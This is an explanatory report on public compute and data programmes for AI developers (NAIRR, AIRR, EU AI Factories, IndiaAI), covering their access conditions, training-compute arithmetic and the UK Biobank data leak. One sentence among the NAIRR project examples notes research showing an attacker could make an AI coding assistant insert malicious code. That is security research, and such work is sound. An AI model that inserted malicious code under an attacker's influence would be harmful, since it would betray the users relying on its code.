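# Government provision of public data and compute to AI developers, and the security and safety conditions attached

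## What governments offer AI developers and what they ask in return

Governments in many countries give researchers and companies free or low-cost access to supercomputers, public datasets and training, so that people outside the largest technology firms can build and study artificial intelligence (AI). The United States does this through programmes such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), Britain through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and the European Union through "AI Factories", centres built around supercomputers. The US Energy Department is adding the Genesis Mission, a single platform for data, computing and models. Users accept conditions in return, many of them administrative, such as crediting the programme in publications. Other conditions govern who may log in, what they may work on and, more rarely, what must happen to the finished AI system.

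### What training a model takes

Current AI models use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set these weights by training the model. They feed in examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process a great many times. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they carry out many simple calculations at once. Training also requires many examples, and engineers who can prepare them and keep a long training run from failing.

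According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a top GPU cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and training a leading general-purpose model typically takes thousands or tens of thousands of them. At those prices, ten thousand GPUs cost $200–300 million, excluding power and buildings. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) states that training a single large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can cost $300–400 million.

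University researchers have much less compute than companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing. It also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) quotes Stanford University figures that put the share above 90% for 2025.

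Data is scarce for other reasons. Companies keep large databases private, and one expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that "industry is at the cutting edge because they have the data." Hospitals hold records that could help researchers study rare conditions, but Klosowski points out that they may have good reasons to keep those records inside their own systems. Skilled people go where the money and computing power are, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that 70% of new PhDs now go straight into industry. Small firms can rent GPUs and hire engineers, but they pay market prices in competition with companies that have billions to spend, and they have no claim on anyone's private data.

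The disadvantage is harder to see in published research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models (large models that other developers adapt to many uses) and surveyed 229 first authors. It found that more computing correlated with more citations and with national funding, but not strongly with whether the authors worked in a university or a company. However, a university group can write an influential paper about a model it could never have afforded to train, so the shortage most affects people who want to train large models themselves.

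### Provision in kind and its near relatives

Public compute is computing time on machines that a government owns, rents or subsidises, which outside users receive free or below cost. An allocation is a fixed amount of that time awarded to an approved project. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from Britain's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes a scheme in which a small or medium-sized business can get 20,000 GPU hours to use within three months, but no funding. That equals about nine GPUs running continuously for three months. Other schemes provide more than computing time. For example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up an operations centre for NAIRR that will combine computing with data, models, software tools and user training.

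A research grant usually comes as money that the recipient can spend with a supplier of its choice, but the legal definition is broader. The U.S. Code's *Using grant agreements* (2017) describes a grant as the transfer of "a thing of value" for a public purpose, and the Energy Department's definition in *Federal Financial Assistance* covers property and services as well as funds. Britain treats free computing time as a subsidy. Under the *AI open access call*, a 2026 offer of up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, the computing time could cover at most 70% of a small firm's costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, and the firm had to fund the rest.

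Public bodies keep more control when they provide computing time than when they provide money. If a university spends a grant on its own computers, the funder learns how they are used mostly from reports, whereas the operator of a public machine can watch the work and stop it. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, a US Energy Department laboratory, allows staff to monitor all activity and open any file without telling the user. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computing facility, allow the operator to halt any program when necessary to protect the system or other users' work.

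An allocation supports somebody else's project, but when a government buys AI, the government itself is meant to benefit. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies use a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's own "direct benefit or use". The buyer's terms therefore describe a product that officials will use themselves.

Regulation binds developers whether or not they have taken anything from the state, but a developer can avoid a condition by declining the resource it is attached to. A regulator may impose a fine, while a developer that breaks a condition usually loses the benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, an analysis for the US Congress updated in October 2026, explains that the Supreme Court likens conditional spending to a contract, which the recipient must accept "knowingly and voluntarily",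 and that the typical remedy for a breach is to cut off the funds. Similarly, an applicant to Isambard-AI who rejects the terms gets no account, and a user who commits a material breach can lose theirs.

This difference matters somewhat in the United States, where the federal government has chosen not to license AI models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's commentary, notes that a presidential order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements for developing or distributing them. Without licensing, a government can still attach conditions to the data and compute it provides, but they apply only to developers who want those resources.

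The test needs care when a clause repeats law that applies anyway. Users of ACCESS, a US programme that allocates time on research computers, promise to obey export-control law under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). A researcher who turns down an allocation must still obey that law, so the clause adds only loss of access to the computers on top of the existing legal penalties.

Recipients may also have no real choice but to accept the conditions. *Conditional Spending*, a legal reference entry, describes the worry that Congress may use funding to buy compliance with an aim that it would normally pursue by making a rule and fining those who break it. The Supreme Court has struck down a funding condition as coercive only once, in 2012, when states stood to lose all their federal money for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. According to the Congressional Research Service,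 some lower courts doubt whether private recipients can use the same argument. Private recipients do have other protections. A condition must be reasonably related to the programme, Congress must have authorised the agency to impose it, and the government may not use it to dictate what a recipient says outside the programme. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) describes scores of lawsuits over conditions that the executive branch has imposed, including threats to universities' research funding. A company that can rent GPUs elsewhere can refuse much more easily than a university whose laboratories depend on federal money.

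### Security conditions and safety conditions

Many conditions are unrelated to security or safety. AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Users of the EU's AI Factories must acknowledge the supercomputer they used in their publications, take part in dissemination events and file a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*.

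Security conditions protect the data or compute itself from theft, misuse or hostile access, for example through password rules and identity checks. Safety conditions aim to limit the harm that the resulting AI system could do, for example by requiring the developer to add certain safeguards before release. Other conditions are harder to classify.

Suppose a start-up with six employees, and no computers beyond their laptops, wants to find better enzymes and medicines by training a model that proposes new proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. The founders need public computing time and public biological data, some of it open to anyone and some available only to approved users. In Britain, the three-month UKRI allocation would suit a company of this size, but the founders would have to read the terms closely, because UKRI invites the development of products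 before their market launch while Bristol's general terms forbid commercial use. In the EU, LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* offers small AI firms free time for innovation on a supercomputer in Finland. ACCESS would be a poor fit, since its users may not seek financial gain. Wherever the founders apply, their model is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for legitimate work and also for causing serious harm, since it might propose toxins as well as helpful enzymes.

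**A ban on weapons work.** NLR forbids the use of its machines to design or develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. This is a security condition because it prevents misuse of the machines. It is also a safety condition when the forbidden work is building an AI model for weapons design, because it prevents the dangerous model from being built, at least on that machine. As a safety condition, though, it is narrow. The start-up is looking for medicines, so it complies with the ban even if its finished model could later help someone else design a toxin.

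**An export-control clause.** Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge to other countries, and clauses about them tend to cover both access and results. The rules on access serve only security. NLR turns away citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea, and NAISS's *Export Control and Sanctions* (2026), from Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, allows use only by people physically in the EU or certain other countries. The rules on results serve safety as well as security. The University of Bristol holds users responsible for export-control compliance in any output of their project, and NAISS tells users to ask their institution's lawyers about dual-use restrictions before they share data or results. If export law covered the start-up's protein model, such a clause would reduce the chance of harm by keeping the model from some foreign recipients,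 but it would do nothing about a dangerous customer at home.

**Governments can require developers to test the finished model for dangerous abilities.** This is only a safety condition, because testing a model does not protect the computer or the data. The executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) came close to imposing such a duty, with land as the public resource. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites for the largest AI data centres, on terms that included an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute. Companies would cooperate in research and evaluations to assess the "national-security or other significant risks" of the models on the site. The clause did not set a result that a model had to reach, so an evaluation could have revealed a danger without obliging anyone to act on it. President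 Trump revoked the order in July 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

The same order called for lease terms that required adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards for property on the site, explicitly including model weights. The operator therefore has to guard the weights, even though they are a product of the resource rather than part of it. This is a security condition because if the start-up trained on confidential patient records, its weights might carry traces of them. It is equally a safety condition because whoever holds the weights can run the model and may be able to strip out any restrictions that the developer built in. Someone who stole a copy of the start-up's weights would have a working protein designer that nobody else could switch off.

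Of the four clauses, secrecy is the hardest to reconcile with the terms of public compute, which often require users to publish. According to its slides, the NAIRR Pilot requires research products to be openly available, and the University of Bristol requires users to make all results freely available for wider benefit. If "results" include weights, the start-up cannot both publish its results and keep its model secret. An agency that wants both open science and secret weights has to specify in writing which products users must publish.

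## Public computing time: who gets it and how much it amounts to

The protein start-up from the previous section would struggle to qualify for NAIRR, the US programme, whatever it planned to do with its weights. Federal agencies and private partners contribute NAIRR's resources, and small companies can usually use them only if they already hold a federal grant. The British, European and Indian programmes are more open to business. They differ in price and size, but most single awards are small compared with the computing a leading AI company uses to train one model.

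### Applying to NAIRR

Eligibility depends mainly on the applicant's institution. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a notice of the call that opened in May 2024, lists universities, non-profits, federal agencies and laboratories, state, local and tribal agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. All must be based in the United States. Applicants need an institutional email address, and requests sent from Gmail will not be considered. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a set of training slides by Michael and Middelkoop (2025), says that applicants generally don't need US citizenship, although some federal facilities restrict access by citizenship. It also says that other commercial entities may qualify for particular offers.

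Suppose the start-up wins a small federal research grant and applies to NAIRR. The founders write a proposal of at most three pages that sets out the scientific goal, estimates the computing and storage needed, describes any support or access restrictions (health records, for example, or export-controlled code) and names everyone on the team. They must already have money for salaries and other costs, because NAIRR does not pay for the research itself, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

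The estimate takes up about a third of the proposal, and reviewers check its arithmetic. In one sample that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, the team had measured an earlier training run at roughly 500 GPU hours. It planned 200 runs across two machines, for a total of 50,000 GPU hours on one and 25,000 hours on the other's specialised AI processors. A weaker sample requests 18,000 hours on computers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU hours. It cites past experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours but doesn't explain how the team got from those figures to the total. The 50,000 GPU hours in the better sample would keep fewer than six GPUs busy for a year.

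Reviews take place about once a month, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas and needs its resources, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team is ready to start. A committee with representatives from every resource provider then matches the successful proposals to machines. Requests have no fixed upper limit, but the committee can reduce the amount or move the project to a different computer. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposal hidden from the private partners, which is useful for a start-up whose idea might interest one of them.

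The advertised waiting time has grown. Argonne promised in its notice that requests submitted by the 15th would get an answer by the end of the month, while the *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the end of the following month. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop were telling applicants to expect an answer within three months, then wait another one to three weeks for access to the machine. Some of the difference may come from whether the matching stage is counted.

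Projects then have twelve months to use their time. The lead researcher files progress reports and a final report, and the results must be open. The NAIRR website publishes each project's title, abstract and allocation, so a start-up's competitors could see its research plan. A team that only wants to try out a machine can request a "Start-Up" allocation, which is unrelated to start-up companies. It covers one resource for up to three months, and reviewers decide within two weeks.

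### From task force to Operations Center

Congress ordered a study of a national AI research resource (NAIRR) in 2020, and a task force of twelve experts from government, universities and private organisations began work in June 2021. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) argued that an "access divide" was keeping researchers outside well-resourced companies and universities from working at the frontier of AI. It recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep the hardware up to date. A central operating body would need another $55–65 million a year.

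The pilot that opened in January 2024 was much more modest. The American Institute of Physics reported that an NSF official told a congressional hearing the pilot ran on existing agency resources and in-kind contributions from industry. It gave early priority to work on safe and trustworthy AI, and on health, the environment and infrastructure.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added up the pilot's initial computing resources in a 2024 blog post. At full speed they could perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second, which CSET equated to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI processor of the time. Meta alone had announced plans to own more than 350,000. The pilot's total also overstated what researchers could rely on. Summit, an old supercomputer due to shut down that October, supplied 87.5% of it, and the rest equalled roughly 600 H100s.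 Most of the machines also served other kinds of science. CSET estimated that the time set aside for AI projects amounted to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once if the hardware never idled.

NSF has since added newer chips. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list includes about 1,360 H100-generation chips across five federally supported systems. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes additions that NSF bought for two linked machines in Illinois, which together give NAIRR projects the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on Nvidia's older A100 chip, or about 300 A100s running continuously.

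The number of projects has risen steadily. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported 350 approved projects in April 2025. About a year later, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. NSF reported over 800 research projects when it announced the new Operations Center in September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported approximately 900 "research teams and educators", which includes people who use NAIRR for teaching.

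The pilot was originally due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The Operations Center is meant to make it permanent. NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will build a single national portal and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources.

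None of this money buys computing power. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids, ruled out spending the award on the machines that researchers use, on research, or on running competitions to choose new resources. The award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought the central body would need. Separately funded teams still run parts of the pilot, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. More hardware may come through the state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, a $100 million programme that NSF announced in August 2026. State and local governments, companies and philanthropists will be partners in the hubs.

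Companies may also get wider access. NSF says the next phase will create "practical pathways" for start-ups and small businesses, but it has not said whether they would still need a federal grant.

### Britain, the European Union and India

Britain's AIRR is free to use, and businesses can apply in their own right. The first stage cost £250 million and consisted of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government has since funded a third, Zenith, also in Cambridge, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice in which the science ministry seeks a host for another machine. Ministers have promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan described this as part of an investment of up to £2 billion in public computing, which also covers a new national supercomputer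 in Edinburgh.

The size of an award depends on the route. UKRI's Gateway route gives up to 10,000 GPU hours to first-time users and to teams testing their code, and UK-registered businesses of any size may apply. The Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000. The largest awards, of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours, came through a call that closed in July 2026. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the call's priority areas, which include medical research and engineering biology. The protein start-up's work would have fitted these areas, but the firm would have had to cover its own share of the project's costs.

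The EU provides computing time through supercomputing centres in its member states. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 AI Factories in 16 countries. Start-ups and smaller firms can get free access, ranging from a trial of up to 5,000 GPU hours to projects of more than 50,000. The machines vary greatly in size. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI, which uses the same type.

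The European Commission has also proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and in February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to help build them. A call for informal expressions of interest had drawn 76 responses by June. The gigafactories would rely on private investment as well as public money, so free access for researchers is less certain than at the AI Factories.

India charges for computing time but subsidises the price. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, the government selects private data-centre companies, negotiates their prices and pays up to 40% of the bill. Start-ups, small firms, universities, students and public bodies can apply through an online portal. In 2025 the government reported more than 38,000 GPUs on offer at an average of about 65 rupees an hour after the subsidy, less than one US dollar. The 20,000 GPU hours that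 a British start-up might get free would cost 1.3 million rupees at that rate, or around $15,000. Unlike an American company, an Indian one does not need a federal research grant to get access, and the price is low enough for a small firm to consider. However, the 38,000 GPUs are spread across many data centres and include several kinds of chip, so nobody could use them together for one large training run.

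### How much training an allocation buys

GPU hours are hard to interpret without knowing what they can produce. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. This total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the run in seconds.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision commonly used in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is therefore

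5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer, including testing and incident reporting. Isambard-AI would reach that threshold after about 53 days if it did nothing else. CSET's calculations imply that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. Isambard-AI could therefore train a model with close to GPT-4's training compute in three months.

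Leading companies train models with far more compute than that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match that, and developers have trained stronger models since. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as Isambard-AI's could reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 60% of the Grok 4 estimate, but it would have to open soon to be near the frontier.

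No applicant gets all of Isambard-AI for three months, so the table applies the same assumptions about speed and utilisation to the awards Britain actually makes.

| Computing time | GPU hours | GPUs running without a break | Approximate training total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway award, three months | 10,000 | 5 | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rapid Access award, three months | 20,000 | 9 | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP |
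| Largest award in the 2026 open call, twelve months | 1.4 million | 160 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| All of Isambard-AI, 90 days | 11.8 million | 5,448 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even the largest award provides only a fifth of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. A developer could exceed the threshold by adding computing time from elsewhere, but public compute alone is unlikely to produce a general-purpose model that the Act presumes to be risky.

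Specialised models need much less compute. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported in 2024 that training its protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3 was among the largest biological models at the time, and the top British award would provide enough compute to train it twice. With such an award, a protein start-up could work at a scale that only a well-funded company could afford a few years ago, and its model would still fall far below any threshold designed for chatbots.

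Most NAIRR users run even smaller projects. Among those NSF highlights, a team in Iowa is training a model to identify crop pests from 134 million captioned images, researchers in Louisiana showed how an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert malicious code, and a group at Cornell tested whether models can untie virtual knots. The last two mainly test how models behave, which takes far less computing than building a large model from scratch.

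### Demand and results

Applicants ask for more than the programmes grant, though the evidence is patchy. In April 2025, Antypas recorded more than 600 requests to NAIRR and 350 approved projects. Some of the remaining requests were probably still under review, and the unmet demand in GPU hours can't be calculated from a count of requests. Antypas also reported, among other lessons from the pilot's first year, that users wanted faster and more interactive access, that the very largest projects might need several institutions to work together, and that there was demand for secure systems to handle sensitive data. NAIRR Secure, a separate part of the programme, is meant to meet that last demand.

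*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation that the British government commissioned from the consultants London Economics. They found that the AI Research Resource (AIRR) had enough capacity for its users during the period they studied. But demand was beginning to strain that capacity as the government made further allocations, particularly through Sovereign AI, a state-backed venture fund that offers computing time to the start-ups it invests in. More commercial allocations could leave less for universities, which had been the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions.

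The evaluation is very favourable. It describes how quickly the machines were set up as "remarkable", and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report puts the return on Britain's AI computing investment at £6 for every £1 of public money. These findings deserve some caution because the users were describing the benefits of something they had received for free, and evidence from rejected applicants would better show what difference an allocation makes. The £6 figure is a central estimate for public AI computing in general, and much of the capacity the government has promised does not exist yet.

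Public machines also age quickly. In November 2025 Isambard-AI ranked 11th among the world's supercomputers and Dawn 92nd. A year later, Salmon notes, they had slipped to 15th and 117th. The US task force hoped to solve this problem with new funding every two years.

Salmon also describes a forecast by Technopolis, another consultancy, in which demand for AI computing rises from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, measured in H100s. The starting figure is equivalent to about four million H100s running all year. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current UK demand for advanced computing. If that meant 15% of the GPU hours, it would be roughly 5 billion a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could deliver running nonstop. The 15% probably describes only the survey respondents, and Technopolis acknowledges that users of national facilities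 were likely overrepresented among them. The forecast supports the view that demand is growing, but it is a poor guide to how many chips a government should buy.

Almost half of the survey's respondents used local or private clusters, and industry relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Demand is spreading beyond the traditional heavy users. Technopolis searched five years of publications and found that AI-related work grew fastest in the arts and humanities, where it rose by more than 200%, though presumably from a low base.

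It is still unclear whether any of these programmes has narrowed the gap in computing access between universities and companies. The survey in the previous section, which showed how few GPUs a typical academic can use, dates from 2024, when NAIRR had barely begun. NSF planned an evaluation of the pilot for 2026 that would answer one of two questions, about either the lessons or the early outcomes in a single priority area. Neither question is about the gap in access that led the task force to propose NAIRR.

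Some individual research groups do benefit. Feng Liu, who studies epilepsy at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, told Government Technology that his group had relied on a small number of local GPUs before its NAIRR allocation. A few dozen more chips can make a project practical for a group like his, even if they don't visibly change the national balance of computing power between universities and industry.

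### Whether public compute subsidises large technology firms

The same companies that can outspend every university also supply much of what the public programmes offer. In 2021, while the task force was still at work, two American research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, objected that building a national resource on commercial cloud services would strengthen the firms whose dominance it was supposed to offset. They argued that public money would go to those firms and researchers would learn to use their products.

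In NAIRR's case, the money has so far mostly flowed from companies to the public programme. According to NSF, Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of time on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together these pledges exceed the Operations Center's entire five-year budget. Antypas argues that the partnership gives researchers a much richer choice of resources and expertise than a purely public programme could. By March 2025, private partners had supported 172 projects and public agencies 266, with some projects using both. The companies also offer things that no public supercomputer can replace, such as access to the commercial models that researchers want to study.

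The reply answers the complaint about public money better than the one about dependence. Cloud credits probably cost a company much less than their face value, especially when the machines would otherwise be idle. But a student who learns on one firm's platform may keep using it after the credits run out. Donors can also stop giving credits. Michael and Middelkoop's slides from September 2025 list Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause", which left three cloud providers available. Some gifts also raise a question about independence. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, so scholars who examine its models may be relying on its goodwill.

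The original objection applies more directly when a government pays for cloud services. India's subsidy is designed to go to private data-centre companies, although many of them are Indian firms rather than the American giants. Britain is moving partly in this direction. Its 2025 plan for public computing included buying cloud capacity to complement the state's own supercomputers, according to techUK, a trade association whose members include technology suppliers. The official *AI Research Resource* (2026) page added a call for cloud access in July 2026. The plan offers some protection against dependence by calling for a range of suppliers and for systems that let users move their work between public machines and commercial clouds. The value of that protection will depend on whether research groups can leave a provider without rewriting their software.

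A government that owns its machines doesn't need cloud companies, but it still has to buy chips. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, as do most of the federally supported GPU systems in NAIRR, so Nvidia gains whether a government builds computers or rents them. With public ownership, though, a supplier cannot withdraw the computing time midway through a project.

Klosowski proposes that universities lend one another time on their research computers when capacity is free. The lender would put its own researchers first and could refuse certain kinds of work. In return, it would receive computing time, access to the resulting model or a share of the funding. This would reduce the need for commercial suppliers. However, it would add few chips to the total, and the universities with the most to lend need the scheme least.

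## Public data: open, restricted and prepared for AI

Computing time is of little use without data to train on. Governments hold or pay for a lot of data, from weather records to hospital files. They publish some of it for anyone to download and release the rest only to approved users. These users must accept conditions on where they store the data, how they use it and, increasingly, what happens to any model they train on it.

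### From open files to secure environments

The Protein Data Bank, which several US science agencies help to fund, is fully open. Anyone can download its protein structures without giving a name, so the protein start-up could use them from its first day. Google DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting a protein's shape.

Other repositories ask users to register or read some guidance first. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, does not count this as controlled access. Under its December 2025 draft policy (NIH, 2025), a controlled-access repository must at least review each request before releasing data, confirm who is asking, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. Approved users may then get a copy for their own computers, or they may have to analyse the data in a secure environment,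 an isolated system they cannot take it out of.

The draft lists eleven types of human data that NIH-funded researchers would have to protect, including genomes, protein profiles, health records and scans of the head. Even with names removed, this data could be released openly only if a law or international agreement provided for it, or if the participants had explicitly agreed and the institution found the risk very low. The draft does not cover non-human data, but some governments are considering whether to withhold biological data that could help someone build a weapon.

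Open data may still be unusable for training. Suppose the start-up collects measurements of enzyme speed from fifty public studies. The laboratories used different units and temperatures, and some gave the same enzyme different names. Someone has to convert the units, remove the duplicates and record where each figure came from. They also have to split the data into training and test sets without putting near-identical proteins in both, because otherwise the model will score well by memorising. Data is AI-ready when somebody has already done this work and described the data in a form that software can read. Antypas (2024) noted in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* that preparing and moving data often takes up most of a researcher's time.

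The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the world's largest and best collection of AI-ready scientific data. It calls for a federal science committee to recommend minimum quality standards for training data, and proposes that funding agencies give researchers credit for datasets they have already released. It also suggests sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. For restricted data, the plan directs NSF and the Energy Department to set up secure computing environments. NSF would also build a portal for the National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project meant to give researchers a single point of access to confidential federal data. The plan includes no budget for these measures. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has its own data rules.

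Britain's nearest equivalent is the National Data Library, which the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto. A government-commissioned plan of January 2025 called for at least five high-impact public datasets for AI researchers, but officials were still designing the library for much of that year. In 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust also promised up to £600 million for a separate new body for health data, the Health Data Research Service. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a critique by the privacy campaign medConfidential, points out that the service has funding for only five years.

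### One request, step by step

Many holders of restricted data organise their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003 and divides the question of whether access is safe into five parts. UK Biobank, a charity whose funders include the Medical Research Council, a public body, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. The table shows how it has applied the five parts, according to the inquiry report it published in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

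| Element | Question | UK Biobank's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Can we trust the users? | Vets all researchers and screens them for sanctions |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use? | Approves only health research in the public interest |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse? | Imposes a security contract and, for most projects since 2024, an online platform |
| Safe data | Could a record identify someone? | Removes names, addresses, birth dates and other identifying details |
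| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Reviews publications |

Suppose the protein start-up wants UK Biobank's protein measurements. UK Biobank accepts companies, but they must show a track record of legitimate health research, which a start-up may lack. Staff check each researcher's background. The founders then describe the project, explain how it serves the public, choose a tier of data and list any new variables they expect to create. If UK Biobank approves, the start-up signs a non-negotiable three-year contract that forbids it to share or sell the data. Its researchers take a training course and log in to a cloud platform in Britain, where they can run their code but cannot download the original files.

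Users of restricted data may want to take results away, such as a table for a scientific paper. In a complete system, the file first goes into an "airlock", where a person or a program checks it for rows that describe individual people. Small counts are also a risk, because if a table shows one patient with a rare disease in one district, neighbours may recognise the patient. UK Biobank advises researchers to merge categories, round figures and suppress very small numbers. If the file fails the check, it goes back for revision before it can leave.

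### How UK Biobank's data reached an online marketplace

Until April 2026, UK Biobank's platform had every part of this process except the airlock. On 14 April an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned the charity that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnosis codes. Alibaba removed the listings after the British government intervened, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

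The inquiry's version of the leak is more complicated than The Next Web's, which described a breach of contract by trusted researchers. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher said that someone not registered on the project had got in through a colleague's account. The third case remained unexplained, and UK Biobank could not independently verify what the hospitals told it. If the two explanations are right, the vetting covered the people named on the application but missed others who used the accounts.

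The platform had blocked downloads of the original files since August 2024, but researchers could still download whatever they labelled as results. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the data and exported it as results. Its check for safe outputs was a review of publications, long after the files had left the platform. The charity knew about this gap, and in 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England not to add family doctors' records until it could check outputs. It estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system, due in the first half of 2027.

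Copies downloaded before the rules changed may be harder to control than data on the platform. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it. Researchers sometimes accidentally publish participants' records when they post their code on GitHub. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such leaks.

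The harm depends on whether anyone can work out whose records they are. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years of anyone re-identifying a participant without that person's cooperation. This is weak reassurance, because anyone who identified a volunteer would have little reason to report it. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, published on the day of the tip-off, Rocher and Morley (2026) accused the charity of playing down earlier leaks and argued that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification. The inquiry acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence" on the risk and proposed commissioning research. UK Biobank contacted about 425,000 volunteers, and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May.

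Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the leak to argue that oversight must continue after a data holder approves a request. The inquiry reached a similar conclusion and recommended a dedicated security team and audits to confirm that researchers delete old copies of the data.

### Secure environments in the United States and the European Union

NIH and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the US programme that handles sensitive data. Antypas said in 2024 that NAIRR Secure would also assemble examples of systems that protect privacy. A researcher who gets time on such a system still needs permission from the data holder to use a particular dataset.

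The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, will require many data holders, including hospitals, disease registries and some companies, to supply data when a national "health data access body" grants a permit. The body has three months to decide and can take three more. The law allows the data to be used for training and testing algorithms, among other uses, but forbids using it for advertising or to set insurance premiums. Users will work in a secure environment and may take out only non-personal data. Patients can opt out.

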